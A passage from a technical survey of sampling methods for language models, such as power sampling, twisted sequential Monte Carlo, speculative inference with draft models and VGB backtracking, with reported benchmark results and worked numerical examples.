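Most of the gain in accuracy comes from majority voting. When the final answer is instead drawn by weight, Chopthin raises accuracy in seven settings, lowers it in six and leaves it unchanged in two. The weighted draw is the rule that targets the power distribution, and a majority answer is not a sample from that distribution, as Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge. Their ordinary and low-temperature baselines are single answers, so the results do not show whether voting over 32 power-sampled particles is more accurate than voting over 32 ordinary samples. One reason for doubt is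 an August 2026 paper by Yang, Sun and Ma, cited by Zhou and colleagues, which found that power sampling can put more probability on correct solutions and still make majority voting less accurate.

### Sharpening against task rewards

In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (April 2026) asked whether the power distribution is a good target. They used the same reinforcement learning procedure with four different objectives. The first rewarded correct answers. The second rewarded answers for being likely under the original model, which is the limit of power sampling as α grows. The third trained the model towards the power distribution, and the fourth combined the power distribution with a tilt towards correct answers. For comparison, they also ran Karan and Du's sampler without training.

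The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the best checkpoint during training and the second for the last.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, Math500 | Qwen2.5-3B, Math500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.2 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 46.3 | 65.8 | 27.6 |
| Trained towards the power distribution, α = 4 | 39.9 / 9.2 | 63.4 / 19.8 | 23.0 / 23.0 |
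| Trained on likelihood | 40.9 / 1.9 | 63.5 / 19.6 | 35.4 / 12.0 |
| Trained on correctness | 51.5 / 51.5 | 66.8 / 66.9 | 43.4 / 40.9 |

Training on likelihood improved the model at first and then made it collapse, although the training reward kept rising. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the optimum itself is bad, and that power sampling helps at inference time because limited computation keeps it from reaching that optimum. They attribute the problem to length, since each extra token can only lower an answer's probability, which makes the most likely answers short. When they scored likelihood over a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the answer had already ended, the collapse largely disappeared. The last checkpoints then scored 44.5% with Llama and 60.0% with Qwen2.5.

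A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model gives one particular short non-answer with probability one in a million, and otherwise writes one of e^60 equally likely correct solutions, the number produced by 300 tokens with 0.2 nats of uncertainty each. At α = 2, the non-answer has weight 10^−12, while all the solutions together have weight e^−60, or about 10^−26. The power distribution therefore puts almost all its probability on the non-answer, but a pool of 64 samples from the model will almost never contain it. As with best-of-N and the overrated answers, a sampler that only roughly approximates the target distribution gives better results than one that matches it.

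Defenders of power sampling can reply that the inference-time comparison looks faulty. At α = 1 the power distribution is the original model, and a chain with proposals at temperature 1 accepts every move, so accuracy should match the original model's. But in the tables of Mittal and colleagues, accuracy drops from 29.5% to 22.4% on AIME 2024 and from 58.3% to 47.7% on Math500 with Qwen2.5. Something other than sharpening must cause this loss, perhaps the adapted code or the evaluation settings. Compared with the same code at α = 1, power sampling at α = 4 scores 5.2 points higher on AIME 2024 and 18.1 points higher on Math500.

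The training runs are also weaker evidence against a moderate α than against the limit. The rising reward that Mittal and colleagues report comes from the run trained on likelihood alone. Training towards the power distribution can concentrate a model on fewer answers than its target contains, as GX-Chen and colleagues found for other targets, so a bad trained model does not prove that the target was equally bad. At α = 1.25, the last checkpoint scored 35.2% on AIME 2024, above the original model.

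The comparison also favours task rewards because all its tests are in mathematics, the subject of the training. Even so, with Qwen2.5, power sampling scored 30.7% on Minerva, another set of mathematics problems, while training on correctness scored 27.2%. Power sampling doesn't need problems with known answers, and Karan and Du's results on programming suggest that its gains may carry over to other subjects more reliably than the gains from training.

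Power sampling still has problems with models that have already had extensive post-training. Ahmadi and colleagues found that a single ordinary sample from the post-trained Qwen3-4B beat Power-SMC on four of five benchmarks, including 82.0% against 79.0% on Math500. Azizi and colleagues had reported gains for the same model on all four of their benchmarks, but they used half the maximum answer length, and ordinary sampling scored only 73.6% on Math500. A tight length limit may favour sharpening, because it cuts off the long answers that sharpening discourages. With 16 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B solved 66.7% after training with a correctness reward, compared with 52.2% for power sampling at α = 4 and 45.6% for the original model.

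Mild sharpening may be enough where sharpening helps. Karan and Du found that accuracy on Math500 changed little once α passed 2. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model on its own answers, weighted by the power distribution of a frozen copy or other teacher model. With a single answer per question, the trained model scored 2.4 and 3.5 points above published results for power sampling with 64 candidates in two comparisons, although training had sharpened it by an exponent of at most about 2.

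## Better proposals, learned lookahead and backtracking

Most of the samplers so far draw text from the reference model and correct the result afterwards. Importance sampling also works with any other proposal q that can produce every answer in the target, if each answer's weight is

w(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)

The exp(KL) rule then applies to KL(π_β ‖ q), the divergence from the target to the proposal, as Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. In the earlier example of 100 coin tosses, the target coin lands heads 70% of the time. Replacing the fair coin with a proposal coin that lands heads 60% of the time reduces the divergence from 8.2 nats to 2.2, and the threshold from about 3,700 runs to about nine.

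A better proposal can therefore prevent weight collapse, but finding one requires additional resources. A better proposal also leaves the target unchanged, so if the reward is too high for some wrong answers, it only helps the sampler find them sooner.

### Learning to look ahead

A process reward model (PRM) can guide the choice of each token as well as the resampling. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their twist function is a learned estimate of V*, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of a partial answer. Write V̂ for the estimate, as before, and

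A(y_{1:h}) = Σ_a π_ref(a | y_{1:h})·V̂(y_{1:h}, a)

for its average one token later. The twist-induced proposal draws the next token a with probability

π_ref(a | y_{1:h})·V̂(y_{1:h}, a) / A(y_{1:h})

and multiplies the particle's weight by A(y_{1:h})/V̂(y_{1:h}). This factor is the same whichever token the sampler draws, so no other proposal gives the next weight a lower variance. The token-level proposal for power sampling rests on the same argument. If V̂ equals V*, every factor is 1 and a single particle samples the target exactly.

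In the earlier problem with methods A and B, the twist-induced proposal starts with A 89% of the time, as the target does, whereas plain SMC wastes many of its particles on B.

The proposal needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. The network used by Zhao and colleagues can produce all these scores at once, but a separate reward model would need one call for each candidate token. For the last token, Zhao and colleagues therefore use the network's learned estimate in the proposal, then correct the weight with the true reward.

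One method trains the twist by minimizing the KL divergence from the target's distribution over partial answers to the one that V̂ implies, summed over all lengths. The gradient raises V̂ on the beginnings of answers drawn from the target and lowers it on partial answers that the current twist makes too likely. This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalizes a twist that gives too little probability to partial answers that are likely under the target. Other methods train V̂ to satisfy the Bellman equation or to predict whether a completion will succeed.

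The compute needed for lookahead depends on where the predictions come from. *LatticeSMC* (2026), which studies dance and music generators, distinguishes three sources. Rewards computable on partial outputs are exact and need no extra compute, sampled completions are unbiased but need a lot of compute, and learned predictors need little compute but have to be checked. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) learns the twist in advance to avoid sampling completions for each query.

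Lookahead also has a limit that training cannot remove, because a partial output may reveal little about the final reward. In the *LatticeSMC* experiments, partial outputs explained 93% of the variance in a future repetition score, but at most 14% of the variance in a score for how well a dance matched the beat.

### Measuring the distance to the target

Zhao and colleagues also give a way to check how close a sampler is to its target. For a single answer drawn from a proposal q, the average of ln w is ln Z − KL(q ‖ π_β), which is at most ln Z. For an answer drawn from the target, the average is ln Z + KL(π_β ‖ q), which is at least ln Z. The gap between the two averages is therefore the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and it can be computed without knowing Z.

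In the four-answer example at β = 0.1, the average log-weight is 2.3 for answers from the reference model and 8.6 for answers from the target. The true ln Z is 6.3. The two averages differ by 6.3 nats, which is the sum of the KL divergence from the reference model to the target (4.0 nats) and the KL divergence in the other direction (2.3 nats).

For an SMC run, ln w becomes ln Ẑ, the logarithm of the run's estimate of the normalising constant. The lower bound comes from ordinary runs. The upper bound comes from runs in which one particle is an exact sample from the target and the algorithm keeps at least one copy of it at every resampling step. The gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the two KL divergences between the returned answer's distribution and the target, so a small gap means the sampler is accurate.

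The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target, which is usually unavailable. Rejection sampling can supply one if the target is not too rare. Some tasks also allow a shortcut. For example, to test a model that fills in 15 missing tokens before a given passage of 10, one can generate 25 tokens and hide the first 15, which are then an exact sample from the target for that passage.

Zhao and colleagues tested the bounds on a 33-million-parameter story model. The target consisted of stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws to find one, and importance sampling from the original model generally found none. SMC with a learned twist and the original model as the proposal brought the bounds close together with enough particles. Using the twist-induced proposal instead required orders of magnitude fewer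 particles, and resampling made no visible difference with that proposal.

### Checks in place of a learned twist

Loula and colleagues avoid training by guiding sampling with programs that check the text. Fast checks, such as whether a grammar allows a token, go into the proposal, while slow ones, such as running unfinished code to look for errors, only change the weights of particles.

Locally constrained decoding is a common technique that uses only the fast checks. At each token, the decoder removes the forbidden options and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This distorts the distribution over whole answers, much as a lower temperature does. If the reference model puts 99% of its probability on forbidden tokens at one step, the decoder picks one of the remaining tokens and makes no further adjustment, whereas the correct procedure also multiplies the particle's weight by 0.01. Loula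 and colleagues apply this correction at every token and resample when the effective sample size is low.

They tested the method on four tasks with 10 particles. The scores below are accuracies from 0 to 1, except for molecule design, where the score measures how drug-like the molecules are. The data-science task had no grammar constraint.

| Task | Reference model | Grammar only | All checks, importance sampling | All checks, SMC |
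|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a planning goal | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.404 | 0.577 |
| Data-science code | 0.213 | n/a | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.618 | 0.620 |

The importance sampling and SMC columns use the same proposal and checks, so the difference comes from resampling unfinished answers. On three tasks, SMC with 5 particles did at least as well as importance sampling with 50. On goal inference, 10 SMC particles were enough to beat importance sampling with 50.

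Loula and colleagues attribute the gains to better approximation of the target. To test this, they estimated ln Z − KL(q ‖ π_β) for each method. Since ln Z is the same for every method on a given problem, a higher estimate indicates that a method is closer to the target. Correcting the weights brought the output closer on all four tasks. The evidence is mixed for resampling, which raised the molecule score from 0.404 to 0.577 without significantly changing the estimated distance to the target. The distance estimates used only one problem per task, so they may not represent the other problems.

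### A smaller model as the proposal

A proposal can also reduce the cost of each sample instead of the number of samples. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025) do this in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*. A small draft model, π_S, proposes n versions of the next reasoning step, and each gets the weight

w(y) = [π_ref(y)/π_S(y)]·exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the large model and r is a PRM's score. The large model can compute π_ref(y) for all the tokens of a finished step in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The algorithm picks a step in proportion to the weights. If the chosen step's adjusted reward,

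r(y) + β·ln[π_ref(y)/π_S(y)]

is below a threshold, the algorithm discards it and applies soft best-of-n to steps from the large model.

The KL divergence from the target to the selected step, before any such replacement, is at most ε if

n ≥ [(1 + χ²(π_ref ‖ π_S))·e^{2R/β} − 1] / (e^ε − 1)

where rewards lie between 0 and R. The first factor measures how well the draft model covers the large one, and the exponential allows for the worst possible tilt. Geuter and colleagues used β = 0.05 and R = 1. At those values, an error of 0.1 nats requires about 2 × 10^18 samples even if the two models are identical, whereas their experiments used at most 256. The bound for soft best-of-N from an earlier section would require about 1.2 billion in that case, so much of the requirement comes from a loose proof. Neither bound explains the method's performance.

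A draft model can also be further from the target than the large model is. In the coin example, a draft coin that lands heads 40% of the time raises the threshold from 3,700 runs to about 96 million. Working one step at a time keeps the divergence manageable. But as with other block-by-block selection, complete answers follow the tilted target only if exp(r/β) is proportional to V* among the possible next steps.

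The experiments paired a Qwen2.5-Math draft model of 1.5 billion parameters with a large model of 7 billion, and a Qwen3 draft model of 1.7 billion with a large model of 14 billion. On five benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, guided speculative inference was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the draft model, and sometimes more accurate than soft best-of-n with the large one. With Qwen3 and n = 16, it took 1.21 seconds per step, compared with 1.82 for the large model, and its accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. Total time fell by 26%, less than the time per step, because it used more steps per problem.

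The algorithm kept between 77% and 92% of the draft steps. Some rejected steps were correct, but the large model assigned their wording a low probability. At β = 0.05, a log-probability ratio of −10 nats lowers the adjusted reward by 0.5, so a step with a PRM score of 0.9 drops to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5 that Geuter and colleagues used.

### Several draft models

Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, reduce the dependence on one draft model by using several. If N samples come in equal numbers from K draft models, the average of the models' distributions,

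ψ(y) = (1/K)·Σ_j π_S^{(j)}(y)

can replace π_S in the weight:

w(y) = [π_ref(y)/ψ(y)]·exp(r(y)/β)

Statisticians call this the balance heuristic. A simpler scheme divides by the sample's probability under only the model that produced it. Suppose the large model and the first of two draft models both give a step probability 0.1, but the second draft model gives it 0.001. If the second draft model produces the step, the density ratio is 100 under the simpler scheme, whereas it is about 2 under the balance heuristic because the step is not rare in the combined pool.

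Rowan and Khisti prove that the KL divergence from the target to the output is at most

ln[1 + e^{2R/β}·(1 + χ²(π_ref ‖ ψ))/N]

and that the balance heuristic gives the lowest value of their general bound among all valid weighting schemes. They stress that the scheme with the lowest bound need not have the lowest actual divergence. The mixture works as insurance. Since ψ(y) is at least 1/K of any one draft model's probability, 1 + χ² is at most K times its value for the best draft model, even if nobody knows which one that is.

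The tests used three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one each for mathematics, general instructions and code, to draft for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, the balance heuristic beat the single mathematics draft model at four of seven sample sizes and lost at three. On 100 Math500 problems, it tied at two sizes and lost at five. With so few questions, most of these differences could be due to chance. The mixture increased the time per step by only 3 to 10%, but none of the draft models was poor enough to show its main benefit.

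### How small scoring errors compound

Without resampling or corrected weights, a twist-induced proposal is the earlier one-particle sampler, whose output small scoring errors can ruin over a long answer. Multiplying the token probabilities together shows why. If the score of a complete answer is its true tilt, the sampler produces the answer y with probability proportional to

π_β(y)·Π_h V̂(y_{1:h})/A(y_{1:h})

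where the product runs over all the unfinished stages of the answer. Each factor is a score divided by its own average one token later. In the earlier example where the PRM overrates partial answers ending in *a* by 10%, the product contains a factor of 1.1 for every *a* before the last letter. An answer with 50 more of them than another is about 117 times too likely by comparison.

The errors do not compound if every score equals the average score after one more token. The scores are then exact values for some other reward, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that the sampler's error does not grow with length beyond the error in the scores. The paper suggests this may partly explain why value functions built to meet this condition seem to guide decoding better than separately trained ones.

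### Adding and deleting tokens

For scores that are not consistent, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proposes a sampler called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. It generalizes a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. From a partial answer y_{1:h}, VGB stays in place with probability one half. Otherwise it chooses among these moves, with probabilities proportional to the weights:

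- delete the last token, with weight V̂(y_{1:h});
- add the token a, with weight π_ref(a | y_{1:h})·V̂(y_{1:h}, a).

An overrated partial answer is easier to enter but also easier to leave, because its score is the weight for deleting its last token. If we multiply all the weights at each partial answer by its reference probability, the move between y_{1:h−1} and y_{1:h} has weight π_ref(y_{1:h})·V̂(y_{1:h}) in both directions. A random walk with symmetric weights spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the moves there. The only move from a complete answer deletes its last token, with weight π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). In the long run, the complete answers that VGB visits therefore follow the tilted target exactly, even if the intermediate scores are wrong.

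The earlier example of a PRM that is accurate but one step late shows how deletion uses new information. The walk adds 0 and 1 equally often, but once a digit is in place, the scores of its possible continuations reflect its value. When VGB moves, it deletes a 0 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 41%.

### The guarantee and its price

Suppose every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of V*, and the true reward is available for complete answers. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that, for a total variation error of at most δ, VGB needs on the order of

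H²·(1 + ε)⁴·ln(1/δ)

steps, up to logarithmic factors. The walk then ends on a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and otherwise has to start again. The repeats bring the total to about H³ steps, which a modified walk that stays longer at complete answers reduces to about H². Scores that are wrong by a factor of two multiply the cost by 16 at any length, instead of compounding at every token. The error falls exponentially as the walk continues, whereas the bound for plain SMC falls only as 1/√N. But SMC can extend its particles in parallel, and VGB has to make its moves one after another.

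VGB is slow even with a perfect PRM. In that case, the total weight for adding a token equals the weight for deleting one, so the length of the answer goes up and down at random. Reaching 100 tokens takes 10,000 moves on average, not counting the times VGB stays in place. The one-particle sampler is also exact and needs only 100 tokens.

A second theorem requires the scores to be accurate only on average over the target's partial answers, much like Golowich and colleagues' bound for SMC, but its guarantee is much weaker. After about H⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ steps, all but a share δ of the target's answers are output with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times their correct probability. With H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, one of these answers could still be 192,000 times too rare.

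### Experiments with backtracking

The experiments mostly compared VGB with the one-particle sampler. With a trained PRM on the three-letter task, VGB came closer to the target, and its advantage grew with length. In another test, a small model trained on balanced brackets, mostly square ones, had to continue strings of round brackets. No setting of block-by-block best-of-N or rejection sampling beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

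In a programming task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target's distribution of lengths better than the one-particle sampler did, with an error of 70 for VGB and 92 for the one-particle sampler. The two samplers were similar in the types of object they used and in the number of distinct test cases.

One task, writing 32 tokens of English without the letter "e", needed no trained PRM. A partial sentence of h tokens scored α^{32−h} if it had no "e" so far and zero otherwise. If the permitted next tokens have total probability L, VGB deletes the last token with probability α/(α + L) when it moves. At α = 0.8, this is 46% when L is 0.95 and 94% when L is 0.05, so the walk tends to delete its way out of phrases that almost require an "e". A language model judge rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from locally constrained decoding for a wide range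 of α.

These implementations stopped at the first complete answer instead of running for the number of steps in the theorem. Stopping early saves time but can bias the output. The implementations also usually needed more computation than the simpler sampler to achieve their benefits.

VGB can correct an early mistake only by deleting everything after it. Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026) remove this restriction in *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* by using models that can fill in tokens in any order. Their walk can erase a token at any position, and is more likely to make erasures that raise the estimated value of what remains. They prove that the number of steps it needs is quadratic in the sequence length if it changes one token at a time. In a bracket-repair task, the walk reached near-perfect accuracy with far fewer moves than the original VGB.

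Backtracking can need much less compute if the goal is one correct answer instead of a sample from the target. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) consider a chain of n steps in which each attempt at a step has an even chance of reaching a dead end. Independent attempts at the whole chain need about 2^n tries, while a method that returns to the last good state needs 2n attempts at single steps on average. They prove that the fastest method needs to store only its best state so far and the latest one.

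Their method requires the expected number of steps remaining from each state. It can be adapted to work with estimates that have independent random errors, but adversarial errors of a fixed percentage can defeat any efficient algorithm. For example, a correct step might reduce the expected remaining work from 200 steps to 198, and a 5% error could hide that progress. This doesn't contradict VGB's guarantee, which concerns estimates of a different quantity, V*.

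### Fine-tuning as a proposal paid for once

All these methods do extra computation on every query, whereas fine-tuning does it in advance. The tilted target is the optimum of the usual training objective, J, so a model trained perfectly on J would need only one draw per query. Suppose plain importance sampling needs 3,000 answers per query and a fine-tuned proposal needs 10. If training takes as much computation as generating 10 million answers, fine-tuning uses less computation overall after about 3,300 queries.

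Zhao and colleagues treat fine-tuned models as proposals in this sense and use their bounds to measure how good these proposals are. The table gives KL(π_β ‖ q) in nats for a learned twist and two fine-tuning methods. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimizes this divergence, while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimizes the reverse, KL(q ‖ π_β).

| Proposal | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in missing text |
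|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| DPG | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

On the first two tasks, exp(KL) is below 4 for every method's proposal. On the third, it is about 130 for DPG and 1.3 million for PPO. These figures are rough because the divergences are averages over 2,000 passages. PPO's objective only weakly penalizes missing some of the target's answers, but importance sampling needs a proposal that covers them all. DPG also had an advantage on this task because it could train on exact target samples.

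High-reward samples are usually missing when fine-tuning is most needed. If the reference model passes a test once in a million attempts, a pool of 1,000 answers almost never contains a pass. A method that trains on the weighted samples then only learns to imitate the reference model, and reinforcement learning on the same pool gets no signal from the reward. The first successes therefore take as many attempts to find during training as at decoding time, though later queries may benefit from them.

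When rewards are graded, training through intermediate targets can reduce the number of samples needed. For a Gaussian reward at a = 6, going directly from the reference model to the target takes about 66 million samples by the exp(KL) rule. If training goes through a = 2 and a = 4 first, and each trained model matches its intermediate target, each of the three stages has a KL divergence of 2 nats and a threshold of about seven samples. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) learns twists in a similar way, because earlier methods were unstable on generative models. It repeatedly samples with the current twist, forms an intermediate distribution and fits the next twist to it.

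Search can also supply the training samples. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a loop that samples answers, checks them with a verifier, fine-tunes the model and repeats, with optional guidance to improve the sampling. If the reward is pass/fail, a PRM can provide the missing intermediate scores. But if the PRM scores an unusual correct method too low, the search may never find an example of it for the model to learn from.
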